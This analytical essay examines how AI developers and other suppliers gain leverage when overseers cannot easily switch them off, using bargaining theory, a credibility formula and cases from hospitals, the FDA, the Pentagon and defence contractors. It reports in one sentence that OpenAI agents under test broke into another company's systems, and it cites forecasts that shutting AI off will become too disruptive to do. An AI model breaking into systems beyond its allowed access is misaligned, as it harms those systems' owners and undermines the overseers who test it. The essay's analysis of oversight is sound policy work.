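# How Being Hard to Replace Gives AI Systems and Their Developers Leverage over Their Overseers

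## What it means to be hard to replace, and whom it protects

An overseer is anyone entitled to constrain an AI system or the firm that makes it. Overseers rely partly on threats. A regulator can fine a developer, a government department can cancel a contract, a company can drop a model it rents, and a developer can shut down its own model. An oversight threat is the penalty that an overseer announces, or lets others infer, for breaking a rule or refusing a demand. Many such penalties take the system out of use, which also hurts the overseer or the people the overseer answers to. If nothing else can do the system's job, the harm may be so large that nobody expects the overseer to impose the penalty. The supplier then has leverage over the overseer, even if it did not seek it.

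A hospital might book every appointment, operation and bed through one AI scheduling system. If an inspector found that the system was illegally putting patients who need an interpreter at the back of the queue, the regulator could order the hospital to switch it off. The threat of losing the contract should make the vendor fix the fault. But the vendor and the regulator both know that a shutdown would disrupt care at the hospital by the next morning, so the vendor has reason to doubt that the regulator would order one.

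A real hospital went through something similar in October 2021, when a ransomware attack locked every computer at the Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel, the only hospital in its area. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel et al., 2024) reports that staff did not know who had an appointment, or even which patients were on their own wards. Over the next eight weeks, surgeons performed about 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same weeks of 2019. Staff kept much of the hospital's work going by writing orders and labels by hand, and births, heart catheterizations and outpatient visits showed no statistically significant fall. The attack also took out medical records and laboratory systems, so switching off a scheduler alone would be less disruptive, but the case gives some idea of what the regulator has to weigh.

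The paper routine is the hospital's outside option, the best result a party can get if the relationship ends. The vendor's outside option is its other customers. The switching cost is the money, time and quality the hospital would lose by moving to another system. It would need new software, transferred records and retrained clerks, and would probably have some weeks of double bookings. Lock-in occurs when that cost keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. *Coordination and Lock-In*, an economic analysis of switching costs, adds that vendors anticipate this and compete for later power over buyers with introductory offers and price wars, so the hospital may have had a cheap first year in exchange for a weak position afterwards.

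A threat is credible if the other side expects the overseer to carry it out because, when the time came, the overseer would be better off carrying it out than backing down. The switch-off order is credible if the discrimination is bad enough, or the paper routine good enough, that a sensible regulator would go through with it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this choice with medicines. In 2022, its inspectors found what looked like metal shavings on equipment at a Sun Pharma factory in India, and quality tests there were months late. The agency banned the factory from exporting to the United States but, worried about shortages, exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. ProPublica found similar exemptions for more than 20 other factories over a dozen years, and at least 150 exempted drugs or ingredients in all. The FDA held back because patients would have borne the shortage,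 which shows that an overseer can depend on a product it doesn't use itself.

### Replaceable for whom, for what, and by when

No system is hard to replace in general. At Hillel Yaffe the same outage barely touched births and cut operations by about two-fifths.

How hard an AI system is to replace can vary greatly between users. Someone who uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a chatbot can switch to a rival the same afternoon. The Pentagon could not switch that quickly in early 2026, when it was threatening to exclude Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), Claude was one of two large generative models on the department's classified networks and the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. The outlet's sources expected it to take three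 months or longer for the military to have a comparable tool there again.

Three months may be tolerable in peacetime but not in the middle of an operation, so the description has to include the period. This kind of protection can also end. The FDA withdrew some drugs' exemptions from the import ban once it no longer feared a shortage.

### Three sources, and how they differ from size

A system can be hard to replace because it is more capable than any alternative, or because the customer has built software, data and working habits around it, which is called embedding. It can also be hard to replace because few suppliers have the approval or trust the task requires, such as a security clearance, an accreditation or a reputation.

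European financial law already roughly separates capability from embedding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that banks and insurers buy from outside firms. Its Article 31, *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), requires supervisors to judge how substitutable a provider is by two criteria. The first is the lack of real alternatives, "even partial", because the market has few providers or the technology is complex or proprietary. The second is the difficulty of moving data and workloads elsewhere, including the cost, time and added risk. Supervisors have used the test to draw up a list of critical providers, whose publication ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, announced in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

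That test does not list approval separately, and the Pentagon's experience suggests it should. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure networks, says that swapping one model for another is simple, but the other steps are slow. A replacement must pass security reviews, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Technicians have to detach the integrations one by one. Staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn another model's errors, and Kahn worries that they would at first keep checking for Claude's. By this account, capability was the smaller part of the problem, though Defense One's sources clearly thought that losing a frontier model mattered.

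Each source of being hard to replace ends differently, so it matters which one applies. A lead in capability ends when a competitor releases an equal model, which most overseers can do little to speed up. Dependence from embedding shrinks if the customer pays to switch vendors. Overseers often control approval themselves, so a government that clears one vendor for its secret networks helps make that vendor hard to replace. The FDA did something similar when it granted Sun Pharma more than 250 approvals for generic drugs after the company had begun to amass violations. Peter Baker, a former inspector, told ProPublica that the agency itself was at fault.

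Being hard to replace is different from being big. The Basel Committee, which writes international bank rules, scores the two separately in *Global systemically important banks* (2019). Size and substitutability each make up 20% of a bank's score for systemic importance, alongside interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity. In the Committee's worked example, which uses invented figures, a bank has only 2.5% of the sample's total exposures but 20% of the assets that banks hold in custody for clients, so it is modest in size but very hard to replace. The two overlap, and the Committee notes that other banks take longer to replace the activities of a large bank. But size can also protect a firm whose customers could all leave. A regulator may hesitate to act against an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users, even if nearly all of them could switch to another, because doing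 so would inconvenience them all at once.

### Three cases

The clearest AI case of being hard to replace is a model that no other can match. A government that threatens to suspend the developer stands to lose whatever only that model can do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored full access only on July 1. Mythos 5 had gone to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government, so the stop also took a defensive tool away from the government's own partners. Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable capability. This helped the company as an argument about danger but did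 not add to its leverage, because a government loses less by stopping a model that others can match.

When an overseer is also a customer of the only capable vendor, it directly bears the loss of cutting that vendor off. The Pentagon, which uses Anthropic's product, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would force anyone doing business with the military to cut ties with it. While making the threat, a senior official admitted to Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

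The remaining case is an evaluator, an organisation such as METR that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety claims. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Suppose that governments, developers and the public came to trust only one evaluator. A regulator could threaten to stop accepting its reports if its work became careless or too friendly to developers. But if the regulator carried out that threat, it would lose the only outside judgement that everyone believes, and any release that needed a review would have to wait. The evaluator is hard to replace almost entirely because people trust it, and a competitor cannot buy or install that trust.

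Evaluators are also vulnerable, because they depend on developers for access. Perez wants the law to guarantee that access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. If the laboratories all used the same few evaluators, this case would no longer be hypothetical.

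### Which penalties need a replacement

Overseers can do more than leave a system alone or switch it off. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, call for safeguards against a serious risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Overseers can also use fines, publicity and the ordinary powers of a customer, so the full range looks roughly like this.

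| Penalty | What the overseer, or the public, gives up | Does it need a replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nothing directly, since the system keeps running | No, unless the supplier would sooner leave than pay |
| Public notice of the breach | Some confidence in the service | Rarely |
| Order to fix a fault or add safeguards | Some delay or lost function | Rarely |
| Limit on one use or one group of users | That use | For that use only |
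| Temporary suspension | The whole service for a while | Yes, though a stopgap may do |
| Exclusion or end of contract | This supplier, lastingly | Yes, a lasting one |
| Withdrawal or shutdown of the model | The model, for everyone | Yes, for every user who depends on it |

An overseer can fine a supplier without having a replacement ready, provided the supplier has strong reasons to stay. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares how American and British banks dealt with their governments in the crisis of 2008. Large American banks could not defy regulators, because their future income depended on the American market. One British bank, which earned most of its money outside Britain, blocked the rescue plan that its government preferred. A supplier with a good outside option may leave over even a mild penalty, and the overseer then needs a replacement.

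Some laws make it harder to penalise a provider whose customers depend on it. Under DORA's Article 42, *Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), supervisors publicly name a non-compliant provider before anyone orders banks to stop using it. Authorities can order a suspension only as a last resort, after considering whether it would endanger the continuity of a bank's business, and they must give banks time to carry out their exit plans. Even the public notice has an exception for cases where it could seriously jeopardise financial stability. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a similar approach to AI. Its clause on full shutdown, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), would have required developers to take into account possible disruption to critical infrastructure. Such provisions are sensible, but a provider can also see from them in advance that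 its penalty will shrink as its customers' dependence grows.

An overseer can lack the legal power to act as well as the will. Perez finds no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States that grants the power to halt a running system; the June order was an export-control measure.

### Leverage on purpose and leverage unasked

A supplier may use its position deliberately. For example, the scheduling vendor might wait until the hospital cannot manage without it, then demand a higher price or a more lenient inspection. Economists call this hold-up, which means using dependence that built up after a deal to extract better terms. Hold-up leaves evidence, such as a demand, a refusal or a lawyer's letter.

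Perhaps more often, the overseer weighs the consequences itself and holds back without being threatened. ProPublica attributes the drug exemptions to the FDA's own worry about shortages, which was enough without an ultimatum from a manufacturer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can likewise keep the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI system but find them increasingly hard to use because it has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further, predicting that switching AI off will become more and more disruptive until economies cannot give it up without risking collapse, though no measurements support this forecast yet.

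It is hard to establish how often overseers hesitate in this way, because the only evidence is a penalty that was never imposed. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, Perez attributed its absence to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. Neither explanation covers an overseer who has both but does not act.

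Unasked leverage requires no ill will, and the software needs no intentions at all. A scrupulous vendor has as much of it as a cynical one. It can protect a dirty drug factory or a company that refuses to let its model be used for mass surveillance. A supplier can give up some of it by making itself easier to leave. During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition" in case they could not agree, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

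## What bargaining theory predicts

Bargaining theory explains when a threat to stop dealing with someone will change what they do. Most of the relevant work dates from the 1950s to the 1980s and concerns wage talks, house sales, newspaper presses and children's playmates. The same reasoning applies, with few changes, to an overseer and an AI developer.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person or group, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more B wants something A can provide, and less dependent the easier it is to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of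 the alternatives.

A vendor has a lot of power over a customer only when the customer both needs the service and has few alternatives. If a hospital books every bed through one AI scheduler and has only paper to fall back on, the vendor has a lot of power over it. The vendor would have much less if five other firms sold the same service, even though the hospital would need it just as much. Emerson thought a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, not because the pitcher contributes more.

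On this definition, A has power over B if A could prevail, even if A never makes a demand and B never resists. The Food and Drug Administration's drug exemptions are an example.

Power can also shift without either party doing anything to the other. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child then moves in and befriends just one of them. Emerson predicted that the child with two friends, who now needs the original friend less, would slowly come to dominate that friendship, perhaps without either child understanding why. In the same way, an AI developer that wins a large new customer gains power over its old customers, even though their contracts stay the same.

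Emerson listed four ways to restore the balance. The weaker party can want what the stronger party supplies less, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative partners. A government could keep AI out of some tasks, approve a second supplier, offer the developer business or prestige that it would not want to lose, or agree on common rules with other governments.

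He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, where the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. An overseer does this if it decides that the rule the supplier broke was never very important. That ends the dispute but leaves the overseer just as dependent on the supplier in the next one.

### Dependence that grows after the deal

A customer may have many options when it signs a contract but few a year later. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the resulting danger of hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs the press to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 towards the price of the press. Once the press is in place, the next most interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. The first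 publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching to the other publisher.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher. Because a newspaper cannot skip an edition, the owner can demand more than $5,500 by inventing breakdowns or threatening to pull out the press. Klein and colleagues considered this threat credible, even though carrying it out would break the contract and a court might forbid it, because even a short interruption would be very costly for the paper. They thought this might be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

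AI developers and their customers can be in either position. A developer that builds a special version of its model for one customer's secure network has the press owner's problem if nobody else wants that version. A customer that has organised its daily work around the model has the newspaper's problem, which is worse the less delay it can tolerate.

Neither side needs a monopoly at the start. Klein and colleagues stressed that many suppliers may compete for a contract, and that market power appears only after one of them has invested in it. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose earlier work they drew on, later called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

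Vendors compete for buyers before lock-in by making introductory offers. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer, so a buyer may lose nothing overall. This works for prices because the same buyer gets the discount and later pays the higher price. It works less well for oversight, because the people harmed may not be the ones who got the discount. If a locked-in hospital's software puts some patients at the back of the queue, those patients did not benefit from the hospital's cheap first year.

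### When a threat is credible

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that a threat's credibility may depend on what carrying it out would cost the party making it. For an overseer that would have to replace an AI system, that cost can be written as

K = S + wT + q(N − T)

The threat is credible if B ≥ K, where B is the harm the overseer would avoid by carrying it out plus the value of deterring later violations.

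Suppose a government department rents a model to process benefit claims. The model wrongly rejects some applicants, the developer refuses to fix it, and the department threatens to end the contract. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | One-off switching cost, such as new software, transferred records and retraining | 20 |
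| w | Loss in each month of the transition, such as temporary staff and late payments | 10 |
| T | Length of the transition in months | 7 |
| q | Loss in each later month because the replacement is worse | 1 |
| N | Number of months that the overseer takes into account | 24 |

Ending the contract would cost 20 + 70 + 17 = 107. Suppose stopping the wrongful rejections is worth 45 over the two years. The department also has three other suppliers, and each would behave better after seeing it act, which is worth 5 per supplier. B is then 45 + 15 = 60. The department would lose 47 by carrying out its threat, so a developer that knows these figures can ignore the threat.

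Most of the cost comes from the transition. If the replacement were exactly as good as the original, K would still be 90. If switching also had no one-off cost, K would be 70, which is still more than 60. The threat becomes credible only if the transition takes less than two months, so a standby supplier would help mainly by shortening T. If no other model can do the work for two years, the department pays the monthly loss of 10 throughout and K is 240. For a model without an equal, T is the time until a competitor catches up, and the customer can do little to shorten it.

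B includes only future benefits. Ending the contract can't help the applicants the department has already turned away, however angry the department is about them. Schelling similarly argued that once a threat has failed to deter, its original purpose is gone and both sides would like to find a way out of it.

The strength of this kind of threat also depends on when the costs and benefits arrive. In the example, 90 of the 107 in costs falls in the first seven months, while the benefit of fewer wrongful rejections is spread evenly over two years. A minister who expects to leave office in six months would be there for 80 of the cost but only about 11 of the 45 in benefits. Short horizons therefore tend to weaken the threat, even though a smaller N also makes K smaller.

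The formula includes only the losses that the overseer cares about. A regulator that doesn't use the system might ignore some of the disruption, which would make its threat more credible and possibly more reckless. In practice, voters, patients and ministers usually make sure the regulator considers that disruption.

K also limits what the supplier can gain from hold-up. The department would pay up to 107 in extra charges over the two years, about 4.5 a month, rather than leave. It can also tolerate misconduct instead of paying higher charges, or accept some of both.

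### When a threat deters

A threat can be credible and still fail, because the developer may not mind the penalty enough. The developer's own calculation is that it should comply if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that it assigns to the overseer carrying out the threat, L is what it would lose if that happened, and G is what it gains by defying the overseer.

Suppose the benefits contract will earn the developer a profit of 80, and the developer could earn 20 by using the same staff and computers for other customers, so L is 60. If fixing the fault would cost 15, the developer should comply whenever it thinks the chance of losing the contract is above 25%.

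If the developer knew B and K exactly, p would be zero or one, but usually it doesn't. It may know roughly what a transition costs but have little idea how much the department cares about the rejected applicants. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the department cares enough to carry out its threat, it will fix the fault, even if the department would have backed down. An empty threat can therefore work as long as the other side isn't sure it is empty. If the department publishes a careful study of how badly it would cope without the model, it removes some of that doubt.

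The developer's outside option has the opposite effect. If other customers would pay 70 for the same staff and computers, L is only 10, which is less than the cost of the repair. The developer would rather lose the contract than fix the fault, even if the penalty were certain.

### Why a poor alternative may add nothing

According to the outside-option principle, an overseer's alternative has no effect on the deal unless the overseer would really leave to take it. This prediction comes from a step-by-step analysis of offers and replies. Economists had often assumed instead that each bargainer first receives the value of its outside option and that the two then share whatever is left, so any improvement in an overseer's alternatives would get it slightly better terms. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested whether such improvements do affect the deal.

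Suppose two equally placed parties are dividing 100 and would split it evenly if neither had an outside option. One of them then gets an outside option worth 30. Under the older approach, that party receives 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. Under the step-by-step approach, it still receives 50, because nobody would leave a deal worth 50 to get 30, and the other side knows this. If the option is worth 60, the party receives 80 under the older approach and 60 under the step-by-step approach, which is just enough to keep it from leaving.

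Binmore and colleagues tested both predictions in a bargaining experiment, and the step-by-step prediction did well. The result supports the principle but doesn't show how strongly it applies to oversight, because bargaining over money in a laboratory is very different from a ministry and an AI company arguing over safety rules.

The principle means that an overseer can spend a lot on a backup and still get no better terms. A department might keep running an older model that handles a third of its claims. If the department would never switch to that model in a dispute, the developer has no reason to offer more. This agrees with the credibility condition, under which cutting K from 107 to 70 achieves nothing if B is 60. The developer's uncertainty makes this threshold less sharp, though, because a better backup makes it more likely that the department would switch.

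The principle covers only what the parties could get by leaving. Each side's losses during a dispute can also affect the deal, and Klein and colleagues noted that delay during a lawsuit can be an effective bargaining weapon. A backup too poor to use permanently might therefore still help a department hold out for a month.

### Binding oneself to an expensive threat

An overseer can try to make an empty threat credible by changing its own incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

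A bet like this adds a penalty, P, for backing down. The threat is then credible when B + P ≥ K, so the department in the example would need a P of at least 47. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling worked out such minimum penalties for several small games. In one of them, the penalty has to be greater than 2 units, and a player who could arrange only a smaller one would gain nothing by it.

Schelling defined a threat as an announcement that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. If one would want to do it anyway, he preferred to call the announcement a warning. A department with B above K only has to warn the developer, but one with B below K is making a threat and has to find some way to commit itself to carrying it out.

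Governments can commit themselves to a threat in several ways. An official can negotiate under a law that the legislature has no time to change. An overseer can hand the decision to an agent whose job depends on carrying out the threat and who isn't responsible for the consequences. An independent regulator that doesn't answer for hospital waiting lists is roughly in this position. Or a minister can promise action so publicly that backing down would be humiliating.

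These methods all have weaknesses. Schelling warned that vague limits undermine a commitment, because both sides will want to conclude that nobody crossed them. The EU's rule that authorities may suspend a bank's technology provider only as a last resort is vague in this way. The other side can also try to undo the commitment. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet, and a supplier can lobby the legislature for an exemption.

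The main danger is that the developer defies the department anyway. Having bound itself, the department would then have to end the contract and lose 47. If it would gain 60 from compliance, binding itself leaves it better off on average only when the chance that the developer gives in is above about 44%. A department that thinks the developer is stubborn or badly informed should probably not take the risk.

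A less damaging way to make a threat believable is to divide it into small parts. Schelling, who had worked on the Marshall Plan, noted that a recipient may not take seriously a threat to end foreign aid altogether, because doing so would be so painful for both sides. A threat to cut the aid slightly after each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. An overseer could similarly withdraw a model from one group of users for each month that a fault remains. This requires a service that can be withdrawn in parts. An overseer could withdraw an office chatbot from a few staff at a time, but couldn't partly switch off a scheduler that assigns every bed in a hospital.

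Suppliers can use the same tactic. If the only penalty is a complete shutdown, a developer can break the rules in steps so small that none seems to justify shutting the system down.

### Objections and replies

The supplier may depend on the customer as much as the customer depends on the supplier. A developer that gets half its income from one government would lose a great deal from a break, so L is large, which helps the overseer. If the developer in the example stood to lose 300 instead of 60, a 5% chance of exclusion would be enough to make it comply. But the developer's dependence doesn't reduce K. Emerson pointed out that two equally dependent parties do not cancel out each other's power, since each can still strongly influence the other. Schelling rejected the idea that a threat must hurt the target more than the party making it. The threat's effect depends on whether the target believes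 it, and each side may doubt that the other will end a relationship that both need. They are then likely to argue over smaller penalties and concessions. Mutual dependence helps the overseer most in those arguments, because a developer that can't afford to leave has to accept such terms.

A fine can work even when the department cannot replace the developer, unless the developer would rather leave than pay. In the example, a developer that expects to pay the fine will make the repair if the fine is above 15. If it can escape the fine by leaving, it will stay only if the fine is smaller than L. L is 60, so the department can choose any fine between 15 and 60. But if other customers would pay 70 for the same staff and computers, L is only 10. A fine of 10 is too small to make the developer repair the fault. A larger fine would make it leave, and the department would then bear the full 107.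 A court that can collect the fine after the developer has left removes much of this difficulty.

An overseer with many suppliers may be willing to lose money on one of them to look tough to the others. The economist Reinhard Selten described a game in which this strategy fails. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open. Fighting a price war in any one town costs the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it shares. The last rival can predict this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would not deter it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If rivals suspect even slightly that the chain might prefer to fight, an early price war can be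 profitable overall because it strengthens that suspicion and keeps later rivals out.

B should include reputation, as part of the value of deterring later violations. The department's threat was not credible with three other suppliers, each worth 5, but it would be with thirteen, which would raise B to 110. The objection is therefore right about an agency that oversees dozens of comparable firms. It is much weaker for a model without an equal, because few other developers are in a similar position. An irreplaceable supplier also learns very little about what would happen to it when the department drops one that is easy to replace.

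Reputation can also strengthen the supplier's position. Schelling noted that a union facing many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, while an employer with a single plant can't make that argument. A developer that sells to many governments can make the same argument to each of them. A reputation for arbitrary punishment may also hurt an overseer. Klein and colleagues expected firms that fear opportunism to invest less in assets that tie them to one partner, and remarked that this applies to private investment in politically unstable countries. Similarly, a government known for dropping suppliers arbitrarily might find nobody willing to build anything specially for it.

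The last objection is that dependence gives a state a reason to take control of its supplier. Klein and colleagues predicted that when one asset's value depends heavily on another, the same party tends to own both, as newspapers own their presses. A state can go further than a firm because it can compel a supplier to deliver or take the supplier over. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. A supplier that becomes too important may therefore lose its independence, and this risk limits how hard it can bargain.

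This does constrain a developer, but it may not help much with oversight. Owning the machines is of little use without the people who know how to run them. Klein and colleagues noted that if an employee can still cheat the owner because only that employee can maintain the equipment, the owner hasn't brought the important asset inside the firm. A government that seized a model's trained parameters would still need researchers to correct and improve it, and they could resign. The government would have seized the model because it couldn't do without it, so it would have the same reasons as before not to switch it off, and would now be responsible for its faults. A developer that oversees its own model is already in this situation. Hospitals and most other customers have no power to take over a developer.

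### The numbers that theory leaves open

The same formula can give the opposite answer. If switching cost 2, each month of transition cost 1, the transition took a month and the replacement was just as good, K would be 3. The department's threat would then be clearly credible, and the developer would have negligible leverage. Which case is closer to the truth for AI depends on the values of S, w, T and q, which the theory doesn't supply.

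These quantities also change over time. S tends to grow as a customer connects more of its software to a model. The quality gap q may close as competitors improve. If it fell steadily to zero by the end of the two years, the last part of the cost would be about 8.5 instead of 17. The monthly loss w might fall as staff get used to working without the system, or rise as a backlog builds. An overseer may not know its own figures until it has worked without the system for a while.

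In the example, a 10% error in w or T changes K by 6 or 7, while a 10% error in S or q changes it by about 2. A department that wanted to know whether its threat was credible would therefore do best to find out first how long a replacement would take and how much it would lose each month in the meantime.

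## The record of contractors and banks that governments could not spare

Long before they bought AI, governments depended on firms that broke their rules or refused their demands. The fullest records are of military suppliers and large banks. They show what officials did when carrying out a threat would have been expensive, and occasionally how expensive.

### Spare parts with a single maker

TransDigm, an American company, makes aircraft parts such as latches, seat belts and battery chargers. It grows by buying firms whose parts have no other maker, and in 2017 it estimated that 80% of its sales came from products only it supplied. Before the Pentagon buys a part, a contracting officer has to decide that the price is fair, which is most reliably done by looking at what the part costs to make. The officer can ask the company for that figure, but can only press for it by threatening not to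 buy the part.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined purchases of 47 parts. Contracting officers asked for cost data in 16 cases, and TransDigm refused in 15. It was the only manufacturer of 13 of those 15 parts. At least five officers said they needed a part so urgently that they had to pay what TransDigm asked. Officers had little more success getting cost data in the purchases covered by the office's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021).

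| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the purchases | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Sample | 47 parts, 113 contracts | 107 parts, 153 contracts |
| Value of the sample | $29.7 million | $38.3 million |
| Parts that only TransDigm made | 39 | 94 |
| Contracts on which officers asked for cost data | 16 | 27 |
| Contracts on which TransDigm supplied it | 1 | 2 |
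| Excess profit, by the auditors' reckoning | $16.1 million | At least $20.8 million |
| Refund | In full | None by 2025 |

The auditors counted any profit above 15% of cost as excessive. In the earlier sample, profits on 46 of the 47 parts ran from 17% to 4,451% of cost, and at the highest figure about 98% of the price was profit. TransDigm objected to the later audit, saying that businesses normally measure profit against revenue, that the auditors had counted real costs as profit, and that the Pentagon paid less than commercial customers did for similar parts. Correcting for those costs could shrink the totals, and the 15% limit is only a convention, which the auditors borrowed from rules for other kinds of contract. The comparison with commercial customers is a weaker objection, because an airline with a grounded plane has no other supplier either.

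The price changes that followed TransDigm's purchases of manufacturers are better evidence of leverage than its profit margins. The auditors could compare prices before and after such a purchase for 46 parts, and 44 of them immediately became more expensive. For 31 of those, the price rose faster than it had under the previous owner. The price of one battery charger had risen by an average of 2.3% a year before the purchase, and it rose by 60.4% in the first year after. The auditors did not adjust for the cost of materials or other changes, but the pattern suggests that many earlier owners had also been in a strong position and had used it less.

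TransDigm did provide cost data for one contract in the earlier sample. The contract was worth more than $750,000, and the law forbids the Pentagon to make a purchase that large without certified cost data unless an exception applies. TransDigm earned 11% on it, the only profit in the sample that the auditors considered reasonable. The only other contract above the threshold was exempt because the part counted as a commercial item, and its profit was excessive. The law works like Schelling's bet on the price of a house, since an officer who isn't allowed to give in can hold out more convincingly. Two contracts are thin evidence, but both had the same buyer and supplier. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $2 million, and more than 95% of the Pentagon's contracts with TransDigm in the later period were below it.

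The Pentagon also knew little about its alternatives. To have a part made elsewhere, it generally needs the rights to the design. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spares, did not know who owned those rights for 62 of the 107 parts in the later sample.

TransDigm's refunds depended on public embarrassment. At a hearing in May 2019, members of both parties attacked the company, and it agreed to repay the $16.1 million. After the later audit, the Defense Logistics Agency sent 31 letters asking for money, including *Request for Voluntary Refund* (2022), but this time some Republicans objected to singling out one American company. A Pentagon spokeswoman acknowledged in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers* that the department could not compel a voluntary refund. The agency told CBS News that it had received none, as reported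 in *Congress scrutinized this CEO's company 6 years ago*. TransDigm could afford to refuse because direct sales to the US government made up about 6% of its total sales, according to its chief executive, Kevin Stein (2022), in *Statement of Dr. Kevin Stein*.

TransDigm is a notorious case, and auditors examined it because members of Congress asked them to. For the later audit, Congress asked about contracts priced just below two legal thresholds, where a supplier has the most room to refuse. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) testified to Congress that the problem was not limited to TransDigm. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Roll Call's *Fight against price gouging on military parts heats up* (2023) suspected that refusals were more common than the department's records showed, particularly for commercial products with a single source. Neither statement gives a refusal rate for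 ordinary sole-source suppliers, many of which may send the figures when asked.

### Buying from firms on the exclusion list

US agencies can bar a firm from new federal contracts for fraud, bribery and similar misconduct, either by suspending it during an investigation or by debarring it for a fixed period. But the law lets an agency keep buying from an excluded firm if the agency records a "compelling reason". The first example of such a reason in the Pentagon's rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, is that only the excluded firm can supply what the agency needs.

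GAO, the audit office of Congress, published the best count of these exceptions in *Suspension and Debarment* (2012). It found that in fiscal years 2009 to 2011 the armed services and the Defense Logistics Agency took action against 915 contractors and made 14 exceptions, seven by the Army and seven by the logistics agency. By this count, exclusion nearly always held.

The exception was very rare for contractors in general but almost routine for one that the Army could not replace during a war. POGO, a watchdog group, obtained the Army's seven memos on its exceptions and found that all of them concerned the Kuwaiti supplier Agility or its affiliates. The government had suspended Agility in November 2009 after prosecutors charged it with fraud on contracts to feed American troops. Within weeks the Army began extending the company's subcontracts, because no other firm could take over deliveries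 in Iraq and Afghanistan in time. In one case that GAO described, the subcontractor supplied 75% of certain material, including generators and water purification equipment. At least some of the logistics agency's exceptions were also for Agility, although that agency had imposed the suspension.

Agility still needed permission for each contract, and the exceptions lasted for limited periods, two months for a warehouse and eight for a dining facility. The Air Force made similar exceptions for Boeing. In 2003 it suspended Boeing's rocket-launch units after documents belonging to a competitor, Lockheed Martin, turned up in Boeing's possession. It waived the suspension at least twice before lifting it in 2005. One waiver let the Air Force buy four Boeing rockets to launch navigation satellites, according to Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004).

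There are probably more exceptions than anyone has counted. The law requires the Pentagon to report them to GSA's public register, *Compelling Reasons Determinations*, but it had reported none of the 14 until GAO asked. Civilian agencies don't have to report theirs, and the register drops old notices after a few years.

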